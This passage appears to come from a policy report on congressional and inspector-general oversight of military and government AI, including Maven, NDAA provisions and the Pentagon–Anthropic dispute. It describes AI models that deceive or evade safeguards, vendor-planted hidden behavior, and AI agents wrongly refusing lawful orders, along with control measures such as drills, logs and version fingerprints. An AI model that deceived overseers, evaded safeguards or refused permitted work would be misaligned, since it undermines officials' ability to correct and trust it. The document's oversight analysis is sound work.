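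Delay also does more harm in some fields than in others. Prosecutors can keep working as before while Congress considers a new system, and the main harm is that they solve some crimes later or not at all. A tool that defends military networks might be useless after a year's wait. Prior approval therefore looks most defensible for the domestic uses on O'Keefe's list, where the government would be using AI against its own citizens. For most military systems, a waiting period with a detailed file is probably the most Congress could manage.

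Congress might approve every system it is asked to consider. Members of both parties want to stay ahead of China, and few would want to be blamed for withholding a tool if an attack followed. Easy approval could make a bad system harder to challenge, since the agency could say that Congress had agreed to it. The vote would at least put on record which members had approved the system.

### Technical expertise inside Congress

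Members can't negotiate over a system if only its owner understands it. O'Keefe proposes a new congressional body, provisionally called the Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), to give members their own experts so that they would not have to take the executive branch's word. Its staff would assess each proposed deployment. They might run some tests themselves, but they would rely heavily on results from the executive branch and outside evaluators, and would need the skill to find flaws in those results. Some would have security clearances and secure computers so that they could examine classified systems. Members could also try out a prototype there.

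CAIRO would have separate majority and minority staffs and a smaller nonpartisan group. The majority party would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. This would have helped minority members such as Raskin and Garcia. But the two partisan staffs may produce opposite assessments of the same system. Congress could reduce that risk by having the nonpartisan staff run the tests and letting the partisan staffs debate what the results mean.

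From 1974 to 1995, Congress had its own office for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It produced about 750 studies under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. Its most relevant work dealt with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. In 1988 OTA told Congress that the system's software might well fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand.

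That study is good evidence that a small office inside Congress can assess a complex and partly secret military system and reach a conclusion the system's owner dislikes. But the missile defense studies angered some Republicans, and when the party won both chambers in the 1994 elections, it cut off the office's funding. Critics also complained that OTA duplicated other bodies' work and was too slow. A full study often took more than a year, so a report on an AI model could easily have come out after the model had been retired.

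CAIRO would have to finish each review within weeks. That seems feasible, because running a fixed set of tests on one system is a much narrower job than OTA's broad surveys of a technology. Hiring qualified people would be harder, because AI companies pay far more than Congress does. GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019. O'Keefe praises its efforts but thinks reviewing deployments would need a dedicated staff.

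Cost is a weak objection. OTA spent about $22 million a year in its last years, less than $50 million in today's money, while the ceiling on the Pentagon's Maven contract alone is nearly $1.3 billion. Political protection is a bigger problem, since OTA's balanced board did not prevent its closure. A staff that each party partly controls might have more defenders. Congress never repealed the statute that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. O'Keefe's partisan teams would probably need a new law.

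## Keeping officials in command of the system

A legislature can approve an AI system on good test results and find two years later that nobody in government really controls it. By then the vendor may have replaced the model several times, and the officials who negotiated the terms may have left their posts. Public command is the practical ability of elected and lawfully appointed officials to direct, limit, replace or stop a system that does the state's work. Officials nearly always have the legal power to switch off their own software, but they may not be able to do so in practice.

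Public command is different from having a person approve each output. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit applications by hand made a decision in every case, but they did not know why the model had picked a family and could not change how it picked. A warship's captain has much more command over an automatic gun that defends against missiles. The captain does not approve each shot, but decides when to switch the gun on, can switch it off, and has a crew that trains to fight without it.

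The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who has pointed out that this does not require manual control. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. That seems reasonable for a missile that flies for ten minutes, but it is less reassuring for software that is still proposing targets months after an officer turned it on.

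Requiring a person to approve every strike does not by itself put officials in command of a targeting system. Suppose an officer must approve or reject each of 60 targets proposed by software. Nobody has settled who answers for a mistake. Only the vendor can change how the software ranks targets, and the unit has no other way to make a list. The software keeps no record of why a building scored highly, and no rival product works on the classified network. A statute could address these problems by requiring a named responsible official, the power to intervene, a manual fallback, records of the system's reasoning, and the freedom to change supplier.

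### The Senate committee's draft and Gillibrand's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules of this kind in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, which it finished on June 10, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes much of another by Senator Mark Kelly. The draft favors autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

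Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had introduced the stricter *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on June 2. It would apply to "high-consequence" AI, which includes software that only combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. Maven is software of this kind, and most existing rules don't cover it because it isn't a weapon. An under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior would have to approve each application in writing before the military used it in operations.

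The table compares the two texts and suggests who could check each requirement.

| Requirement | Committee's draft | Gillibrand's bill | Who could verify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named responsibility | Commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" | An identified decision-maker or chain of them | A committee that calls the person to testify |
| Power to intervene | Supervision, monitoring data and a way to stop the system | Authority and practical ability to pause, override or stop | Pentagon testers, with timed drills |
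| Manual fallback | Fail-safes that allow manual control | Fallback procedures before approval | Observers at an exercise with the system off |
| Records | Data and logic behind target selection; a store of incidents | Logs that can support an investigation | Investigators who can rerun old cases |
| Change of supplier | Separate sections on competition and alternative models | No provision | Testers who run the same cases on a rival model |
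| Nuclear limit | No AI decision to launch or detonate | Also no AI selection of targets | A few cleared people who can trace the launch process |

Another approach to tools like Maven, proposed in a House draft, is to extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to planning. That would fill a gap, but the directive's reviews are suited to weapons that select and engage targets. It isn't obvious what tests a chatbot that predicts an enemy's response to a blockade would have to pass in such a review.

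### Responsibility and the power to intervene

The committee's draft places responsibility on commanders and operators in general. Gillibrand's bill would go further by requiring the Pentagon to identify the accountable people in a notice to the armed services committees 15 days before first use. A committee could check compliance without technical help by summoning the named officer and asking what the system does badly, who can change it and when anyone last overruled it.

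The bill is weaker because it also accepts an "accountable chain of decision-makers". If six officers share responsibility, each can reasonably say that another was supposed to catch the mistake. Congress could require one named person at the top of the chain, and an updated name whenever that person changes jobs, which officers do every few years.

The notice also covers a "category" of application rather than each system. After reporting AI for target recommendation, the Pentagon could arguably introduce a second product, or a much larger version of the first, without telling the committees again.

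The bill requires both the authority and the "practical ability" to stop a system. Someone with the authority may still be unable to stop it quickly. Suppose a system proposes a target every ten seconds, an operator needs two minutes to notice a fault, and shutting down takes another minute. The system will propose 18 more targets between the fault and the shutdown. Only a surprise drill can measure that delay, because an operator who expects a fault will notice it faster.

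It is also hard to tell whether operators would use their power to overrule a system. If they have not overruled it in a thousand cases, the system may be excellent or they may have stopped checking its output. Testers can find out by planting errors in training sessions. If operators catch 45 of 50, human review is doing some good, but if they catch only five, it is mostly a formality.

Under the committee's draft, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to make sure these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If Congress accepts the cut, the office will have far fewer people to enforce the rules.

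### Working without the system

The committee's draft requires fail-safes that allow manual control. This makes sense for a drone, which a pilot can take over, but much less for Maven, which let about 20 people match the work of a cell of more than 2,000. If Maven failed, its operators would have nothing to control manually and would need roughly 2,000 more trained people, who now have other jobs.

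Gillibrand's bill is better suited to that problem because it requires an agency to have "fallback procedures and mission-continuity measures" before approval and to describe them to the committees. But an agency could satisfy it with a document that nobody has tried to follow. A stronger rule would make the agency state how much work it could do without the system, such as a tenth of the usual number of targets within two days, and demonstrate that once a year with the system off.

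Such exercises cost money and take people away from their normal work to practice skills they may never need, so Congress would have to reserve them for systems whose sudden loss would be dangerous. But they provide some of the most convincing evidence a committee can get, because it can see whether a unit produces a usable target list without the software.

The committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also has a section on assessing how AI affects the skills troops retain and another on how chatbots affect the abilities of the Pentagon's workforce. Congress could learn from the results if people are losing the skills to work without AI before anyone has to rely on those skills.

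### Records of how the system chose

After the US strike on the Iranian elementary school, Raskin and Garcia had to ask whether AI had played a part. The committee's draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, which should make it possible to answer that question. Gillibrand's bill would require logs good enough for an investigation, and would let the responsible official see the basis for important outputs "to the extent technically feasible".

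Software can easily log much of the information in a useful record, including the model version, the images and reports the model used, the score it gave, which of those sources the operator opened, and how many seconds passed before the operator clicked "approve". Recording how the model reached its output is harder. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not describe the process that produced the output.

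If investigators can rerun a case, they can test directly what caused an error without interpreting the model's internal numbers. Suppose they suspect that an old map led the software to classify a school as a barracks. They could give the same model the same inputs with a current map and see whether it still classifies the school that way. But someone must have kept the exact version of the model, and vendors routinely retire old versions. A contract would have to require the vendor to preserve each version or leave a copy with the government.

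The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are the most useful of these for prevention and the easiest to leave out, because people outside the unit may not know they happened. Aviation regulators have dealt with this by giving pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. A military repository would probably need similar protection.

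Under both texts, the armed services committees would learn of some incidents. The committee's bill would give large AI contractors 72 hours after discovering an acute national security risk to tell the secretary of defense, who would then have seven days to tell the committees. The rule covers contractors that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a developer that has. Using another developer's model would therefore not exempt a company such as Palantir.

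Gillibrand's bill has no minimum contract size. It allows 72 hours to report theft or tampering and seven days to report worrying model behavior, such as deceiving people or evading safeguards. The secretary then has the same seven-day period. Unlike Representative Moran's bill, Gillibrand's also covers incidents the Pentagon discovers itself.

### Freedom to change supplier

Officials who can't replace a supplier have to accept its prices, its updates and its view of what the product should do. The Pentagon had this problem with Claude, which was the only model on its classified systems in February 2026. Gillibrand's bill has no rule on changing suppliers, which is probably its biggest omission. The committee's bill has sections on competition in AI procurement and on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform.

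Basumallik and colleagues report that President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying rules so that they could quickly adopt advanced models "from multiple vendors". But having three chatbots to choose from for office work doesn't mean that the Pentagon can replace the model inside Maven. Engineers adapt the surrounding software to one model's behavior, and operators learn which mistakes to expect from it.

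A committee could ask an agency to test its replacement model. The agency would run last month's cases through that second model, count how often the results differed, and report how long the switch took. Keeping a second model ready means paying for, securing and testing two products, so requiring one makes most sense for the few systems that an agency would struggle to do without.

### Nuclear weapons and a vote on autonomous weapons

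The committee's draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Gillibrand would also ban the use of AI to select nuclear targets. Under the committee's draft, software could choose the targets and assemble the options in a crisis, and a president with a few minutes to decide would pick one.

Neither ban clearly covers early warning, where AI might examine satellite data and report that missiles are on the way. A president could then make a fully human decision based on a false alarm. These bans are also the hardest provisions to verify, because a checker would have to trace how information moves through the nuclear command system, and very few people are allowed to do that.

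Gillibrand's bill would forbid other autonomous weapons too, apart from listed exceptions such as supervised systems that defend a base or a ship from incoming attack. To permit any other autonomous weapon, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. The Senate committee would have 20 days to consider the resolution, and floor debate would be limited to ten hours, so 41 senators could not block a vote. Permission would expire after three years. O'Keefe's more general plan for prior approval has neither a guaranteed vote nor an automatic expiry.

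The drafting still needs work. The House gets no matching right to bring the resolution to a vote, so its leaders could leave it on the calendar. The ban also covers development, so under a literal reading the Pentagon would need an exception before it could build a prototype, and Congress would have to judge the weapon from a description. O'Keefe's exemption for testing avoids that problem.

### What is law in December 2026

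The fiscal 2027 NDAA was not yet law on December 8, when the House Armed Services Committee released a 4,110-page final text, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate published its own version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Senators wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a measure to fund the government past that Friday. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so some version will very likely become law.

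Congress has not yet settled which of the committee's June provisions will become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, which could help a committee check other rules. But the requirements for human judgment, fail-safes and target records, the nuclear ban, the incident repository and the seven-day notices to Congress are still proposals. Negotiators can drop a provision at this stage without a separate vote. Gillibrand's bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

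The fiscal 2026 act, which is already in force, requires less. Under it, Basumallik and colleagues explain, the Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Slotkin's bill would cut the deadline to five days and also require test results.

The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year. Maven and GenAI.mil easily qualify, but a tool used by 40 war planners would not, even if it influenced a military campaign. The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of each main milestone, so members will have several chances to ask about smaller systems.

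By the end of January 2027, a steering committee of senior officials must also send Congress a strategy for advanced AI, including safeguards to keep people making the important decisions. As of June 30, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline. The department will assess itself under both provisions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

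### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

With few limits in statute, the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic fought over who could set them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks on the terms of use then broke down because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February 2026, the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

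The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" and concluded that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic disagreed with the decision and was considering further review.

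The Pentagon argues partly on democratic grounds. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, but they don't elect an AI company's managers. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has a veto over public policy, which it might use in the middle of a war. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a narrower version of this worry, writing that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the contract allowed.

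Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells and say so openly, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Both sides have read the limits in a contract, unlike a hidden change to a model, which would be sabotage. In the Washington case, the company argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. The California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing the department's views on AI.

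Each side has reason to worry about the other's power. A supplier's limits apply only to its own product, and the Pentagon could turn to companies that don't insist on them. The supplier can also drop its limits when it needs money or changes its management. But a standard of "all lawful purposes" restricts little where few laws apply. The main rules on autonomous weapons, for example, are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

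Congress could settle much of the dispute by enacting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Those limits would bind every supplier and every future defense secretary, and vendors would have less reason to negotiate their own. The Pentagon could keep its "lawful purposes" clause, which would then exclude any use the new limits prohibited. Gillibrand's bill covers both subjects. The Senate committee's draft is less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, according to the Arms Control Association. Even if that draft became law, it might leave the dispute over surveillance unresolved.

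Legislation would not remove the fear that a vendor could secretly change the model. The government could reduce that risk by running the model on its own machines, refusing automatic updates and testing each new version before installing it. The vendor could not then alter the model during an operation. Testers might still miss behavior the vendor trained into the model before delivery, which is another reason to keep a second supplier.

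### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and three co-authors argued in 2025 for "law-following AI", AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. They think the need is greatest in high-stakes work such as government, where software might replace people who can refuse an unlawful order.

Suppose an official tells an AI agent to collect six months of a journalist's location data. A law-following agent would check whether the request needs a warrant. If it did and there was none in the file, the agent would decline, explain why and record the request. The official could then get a warrant, show that the agent had misread the law, or drop the matter.

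The objection is that such an agent weakens command. Government lawyers often disagree about the law, and an agent that refused every order with a good legal argument against it would take decisions away from officials and courts. If the vendor trains the agent's view of the law, the result closely resembles the supplier's veto that worried the Pentagon, while an agent trained by the executive may learn to accept whatever the executive says is legal. An enemy could also exploit the refusals, for instance by disguising a missile launcher as an ambulance.

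Military law offers a partial model for when an AI agent should refuse an order. American service members must presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. An AI agent could use the same threshold and leave doubtful cases to people. Refusing a patently illegal order doesn't reduce officials' authority, because no official has the authority to give such an order.

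Mistaken refusals would still be a serious problem, because illegal orders are rare. Suppose an agency gives its agents a million orders a year, of which 20 are patently illegal. The agents refuse 19 of those, but they also wrongly refuse one in every thousand lawful orders. That makes about 1,000 mistaken refusals, or 98% of all refusals. If every refusal were final, the agency would soon demand a model that never refused anything.

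It would be better for a refusal to start a review. The agent would decline the order, and a lawyer outside the chain of command that gave it could override the refusal in writing. Reviewing 1,019 refusals a year at 15 minutes each would take about 255 hours, which one person could handle. The lawyer's name would be on every override, so an investigator would know whom to ask. The official who gave the order should not be able to override the refusal alone, since that would remove most of the protection.

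This works when there is time. A one-day delay rarely ruins a criminal investigation, but a ten-second refusal could sink a ship under missile attack. For defensive weapons, it makes more sense to set the legal limits beforehand and review the engagement afterwards. Government lawyers and commanders already do this for weapons that act faster than people can.

Testers can check part of the design by giving an agent thousands of invented orders, some plainly illegal, some illegal but disguised as routine, and most lawful. They would count how often the agent obeyed illegal orders and how often it refused lawful ones, and repeat the test after each update. Good results would not prove that the agent had no hidden loyalties. They also would not apply to a different version that the agency might install later, perhaps one trained not to refuse.

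A simple way to check for that last problem is to compare the digital fingerprints of the version that passed the tests and the version in use. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in them. The calculation is quick, but someone from outside the agency needs permission to run it on the agency's machines.

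## What inspectors general can and cannot check

Comparing the tested version of an AI system with the version in use requires a security clearance, access to the agency's computers, and a job that doesn't depend on pleasing the people who run the system. In the US government, inspectors general, the independent investigators inside agencies, come closest to meeting these requirements. So far, their public findings on AI have mostly concerned management, and few describe how well the systems work. Since January 2025, the president has dismissed most of the inspectors general in the Cabinet departments.

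### Powers and deadlines

Congress has created more than 70 inspector general posts by statute, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025). The president fills 36 of them with the Senate's approval, and must choose people "solely on the basis of integrity and demonstrated ability". An inspector general works under the general supervision of the agency's head, who normally may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. The president can remove an inspector general, but must first give both chambers of Congress 30 days' notice and written reasons.

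The law also gives inspectors general broad access. A June 2026 memo from the Pentagon's office of inspector general, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, describes a right of access to personnel and materials "as we determine necessary". The inspectors therefore decide what is relevant, which puts them in a stronger position than a committee asking for documents. They can also subpoena documents and data from contractors.

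Each office reports on its work every six months. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) explains that the report goes to the agency's head by April 30 or October 31. The head may not edit it, but has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 to publish it. If an office found a flaw in an AI system on April 1, the regular report might not reach Congress until November 30. Offices often issue individual audits sooner. The inspector general reports particularly serious problems to the agency's head immediately, and the head has seven days to tell Congress.

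Intelligence employees can use the inspector general to warn Congress about a classified program. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An engineer who saw a targeting model fail could lawfully reach Congress this way in about three weeks. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the engineer may go to the committees directly, but only after notifying the agency's head and following security rules. Courts cannot review how the officials handled the complaint.

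Some department heads can halt an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds. The U.S. Code lets the homeland security secretary do so to protect certain information, to preserve national security, or to prevent "a significant impairment to the interests of the United States", a phrase that could be read very broadly. The secretary must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days. The attorney general and the treasury secretary have similar powers, and in their departments the inspector general must send notice of the decision to congressional committees within 30 days. The defense secretary can also stop inquiries that involve operational plans or intelligence, and Congress must be notified.

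The duty to tell Congress discourages use of this power, but a department can get much of the same effect without using it. In February 2026, Senator Tammy Duckworth wrote that the Department of Homeland Security's general counsel had reminded the inspector general's office that the power existed. The department does not have to notify Congress of such a reminder. The following month, in a letter from DHS OIG, the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. He conceded that the reporting rule he cited had technically lapsed.

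The department had denied his office access to at least eight databases, according to Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability*. Kristi Noem, then the secretary, denied blocking him and said he only needed to explain what he wanted. Although the dispute was not about AI, the same tactic would work well against an AI audit, because an inspector needs access to a database to check a model that depends on it.

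### What the AI reviews found

The most important review for military AI is a joint evaluation of Maven by the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. The Pentagon's inspector general began it on its own initiative, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration*. The two offices issued a classified report on February 10, 2026, and the Pentagon's inspector general offers no redacted version.

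NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) contains a short public summary of an evaluation of how effectively NGA had built Maven into its own imagery work and supplied it to the rest of the military. The inspectors found "significant progress", in line with Pentagon policy, but also found that NGA had no formal process for deciding which Maven capabilities should come first, or for standardizing and maintaining them. The summary describes this problem as outside the scope of the evaluation, yet it led to the only recommendation, to write down such a process and set milestones.

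The summary includes no response from NGA, and the recommendation was still open in June. The Pentagon withholds the recommendation as classified in its public entry for the report, DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026), although NGA's inspectors had apparently published it in their own summary. Even two offices that worked on the same evaluation can apply secrecy rules inconsistently.

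The lack of a process for setting priorities matters in a program that had grown as fast as Maven, but legislators can't learn from the summary how often Maven mistakes one object for another. The classified report may include error rates, though the evaluation's stated objective was about integration. The evaluation covered NGA's part of Maven, not the parts that don't deal with imagery, which the Pentagon's AI office had taken over. In March 2026, NGA's inspectors began work on two classified alerts about the agency's support for targeting and for combatant commands. Those alerts may come closer to what a committee needs, but the public knows little beyond their titles.

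Another Pentagon audit examined Advana, a platform run by the department's AI office that gathers data from 437 systems. Auditors found that the office had not put in place several required controls on the connections between Advana and its sources, which created operational and security risks, MeriTalk reported. Such controls help ensure that data arrives complete and unaltered. Even a good model can give bad answers when its data is incomplete or altered, so auditors can learn a lot about an AI system from an ordinary data audit, without examining the model.

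The most useful public findings come from a civilian department, Veterans Affairs. Between October 2025 and February 2026, its inspector general studied VA GPT and Copilot Chat, the AI chat tools that clinical staff were using. According to FedScoop, the inspectors found that the department had provided the tools without proper oversight or safeguards, which created "risks for patient safety" and left it with little ability to monitor errors. A separate pilot program for drafting clinical notes seemed better governed. Because these findings are public, a member of Congress without a clearance can use them in a hearing.

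Agencies can be slow to act on inspector general reports. In November 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, released an evaluation of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's AI services and governance (DoD OIG, 2024). It found that some of the office's work was overdue. More than 19 months later, after Storch had lost his job, the inspector general's office, now DoW OIG, opened a follow-up to learn what had happened to the AI recommendations still open from that evaluation and four other reports. Two of the five reports are classified and two are about quantum technologies, so the 2024 evaluation is the only public one mainly about AI.

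### The dismissals and the court rulings

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including Storch, in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Storch v. Hegseth*. Lawfare reported that, among the Cabinet departments, only Justice and Homeland Security kept their inspectors general. Congress did not receive the 30 days' notice or a separate explanation for each dismissal.

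Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that the president had violated the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The president could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later, and in her view losing a month of work was not irreparable harm. She postponed other questions, including what else the plaintiffs might recover, until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.

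The Court decided that case on June 29, 2026. The decision overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of some expert agencies from removal by the president, as Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. The notice rule for inspectors general might survive, because it delays a dismissal without preventing it. But a law that let the president dismiss an inspector general only for misconduct would now be very hard to defend. In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, so the eight may still win some relief, though probably not reinstatement.

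The president has removed about 20 inspectors general, according to Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*. The Senate has confirmed eight replacements, including those for the Defense Department, the CIA and the intelligence community as a whole. Most of the eight have ties to the administration. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that Cheryl Mason, for example, was a senior adviser to the Veterans Affairs secretary before she became the department's inspector general.

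The most troubling case for military AI involves the new defense inspector general, Platte Moring, whose staff proposed evaluating military targeting in US strikes on boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. Moring froze the proposal because he wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review "could become highly political", according to Executive Functions. If the defense secretary had formally stopped the review, congressional committees would have been entitled to an explanation, but no law requires anyone to tell Congress when an inspector general decides not to start a review.

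Inspectors general with political ties can still scrutinize their agencies. Mason's office published the critical findings on AI chat tools, and the labor inspector general, a former Republican congressman, has aggressively investigated the labor secretary. Most of the other Senate-confirmed posts are vacant. Career officials run many of these offices because a 2022 law generally requires the president to choose acting inspectors general from senior staff at inspector general offices. As acting defense inspector general, Steven Stebbins, one of these career officials, completed a very critical report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal.

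The leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had sent Stebbins a request, which Executive Functions argues strengthened his position. A committee that wants an inspector general to examine Maven's errors would benefit from making a bipartisan request too. Acting officials can fill an inspector general post only temporarily because the law limits how long they may serve. Acting service in the Education Department's inspector general post exceeded that limit, according to GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*.

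The offices also have less capacity. By May 2026, the average Cabinet department's office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024, the Partnership for Public Service found. In the first half of fiscal 2026, these offices issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than their average for 2020 to 2024. These figures don't measure the quality of the reports, and government shutdowns probably disrupted some of the work. But an office that loses staff tends to cut work that no law requires, including reviews like the one of Maven.

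Congress could require some AI reviews. Inspectors general must already arrange an independent evaluation of their agency's information security every year, and the one at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) includes tests of selected systems. A similar law could require each office to test a sample of its agency's most consequential AI systems. An inspector general could then no longer choose to avoid targeting systems unless the law changed. The law would have to specify testing, because an office could easily meet a yearly duty to "review AI governance" with a questionnaire.

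### What it takes to inspect a model

Suppose an inspector general wants to know how often a targeting system is wrong. The staff could draw 500 of the system's past suggestions at random, hide its scores, and ask independent analysts to judge each suggestion from the original images. If the analysts found 25 mistakes, the error rate would be about 5%, and very probably between 3% and 7%. The calculation is quick, but getting the cases could take months, and the law guarantees only some of what the inspectors would need.

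| What inspectors need | What the law gives them | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs | Access to those the agency keeps | No general duty to keep detailed logs |
| Test results | Access to those the agency holds | The agency never ran the test, or only the vendor has the results |
| The model | Arguably access to a copy on government computers | No explicit right to run experiments on it |
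| The vendor's records | Subpoenas for documents and data | The company resists in court, or has deleted the old version |
| Skilled staff | Authority to hire within the budget | Shrinking offices and much higher pay at AI companies |

Inspectors general have a strong right of access, but only to material that exists. If a system never recorded which images it used, an inspector can only report that the records are missing. The Senate committee's proposed requirement to log the data and logic behind target selection would therefore help inspectors general as much as commanders.

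Contracts could fill the gaps on the vendor's side. The audit clauses in federal contracts mostly cover costs and prices, not a model's mistakes. A better clause would let the inspector general test the model, including any old versions the vendor must preserve. Vendors would reasonably want limits on who sees their weights, and testing on the government's own machines would address much of that concern.

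Caputo proposes a standard file for each AI system, a "Model and System Dossier" that records its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify which updates require a new legal process. The proposal is meant for administrative decisions that people can challenge in court, which excludes most targeting and intelligence work, but a classified version would be useful to inspectors general. Their staff would still have to check a few entries against the real system, because the agency would write the file, but they would not have to reconstruct the system's history.

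An agency may not know what software it has. In September 2025, the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) issued an alert about unauthorized applications on the agency's networks. By March 2026, the inspector general's office reported, managers had worked out how the software got there but had not finished removing or properly vetting it. The public summary does not identify the applications. An inspector who relied on the agency's own list of AI systems could miss any that were installed without authorization.

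Finding people to do this work has also become harder. The inspectors general share a council that trains their staff and runs the website where many of their reports appear. According to the watchdog group CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, the council told Congress in September 2025 that OMB had decided to withhold its funding for the coming year, which left the council unable to operate. The website was publishing reports again by the following summer. Even with the funding back, few offices can afford enough machine-learning specialists to cover every system, so a shared team that moves between agencies would probably make more sense.

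### A board for national security AI

An inspector general normally covers one agency, but a dozen agencies may use the same AI system. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board works across agencies, but only on counterterrorism programs. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, proposed that Congress either extend the board's mandate to all AI in national security systems or create a new body to oversee it.

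The board or its replacement would review a system from the first decision to deploy it through later changes, and could recommend that an agency stop using it. A senior official in each agency would have to tell the board about every existing or planned national security AI system. The law would explicitly give the board access to models, the data behind them, and their training and testing, which is clearer authority than inspectors general now have. The board could also obtain a subpoena against a vendor, but only through the attorney general, who might not want to help.

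The board would need to be much larger. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for Homeland Security's inspector general. The chair was its only full-time member. The board had produced eight public reports and four follow-up assessments since its creation. Even so, those reports showed that outsiders could examine secret surveillance programs and publish useful findings about them.

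The independence of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is now a harder problem than its mandate, because a broader mandate would achieve little if the next president could remove every member. In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left one member and no quorum. The law allows no more than three of the five members to come from one party, but it can't make a president fill the other seats. After *Slaughter*, Congress would also struggle to protect members from removal.

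This strengthens the case for putting the experts inside Congress, as O'Keefe suggests, because a president can't dismiss congressional staff. Congress could give their office the access rights that *Just Security* proposed for the board. The executive branch would probably resist handing models to another branch, and members of Congress would have to decide how hard to press for access.

### Specialist inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain

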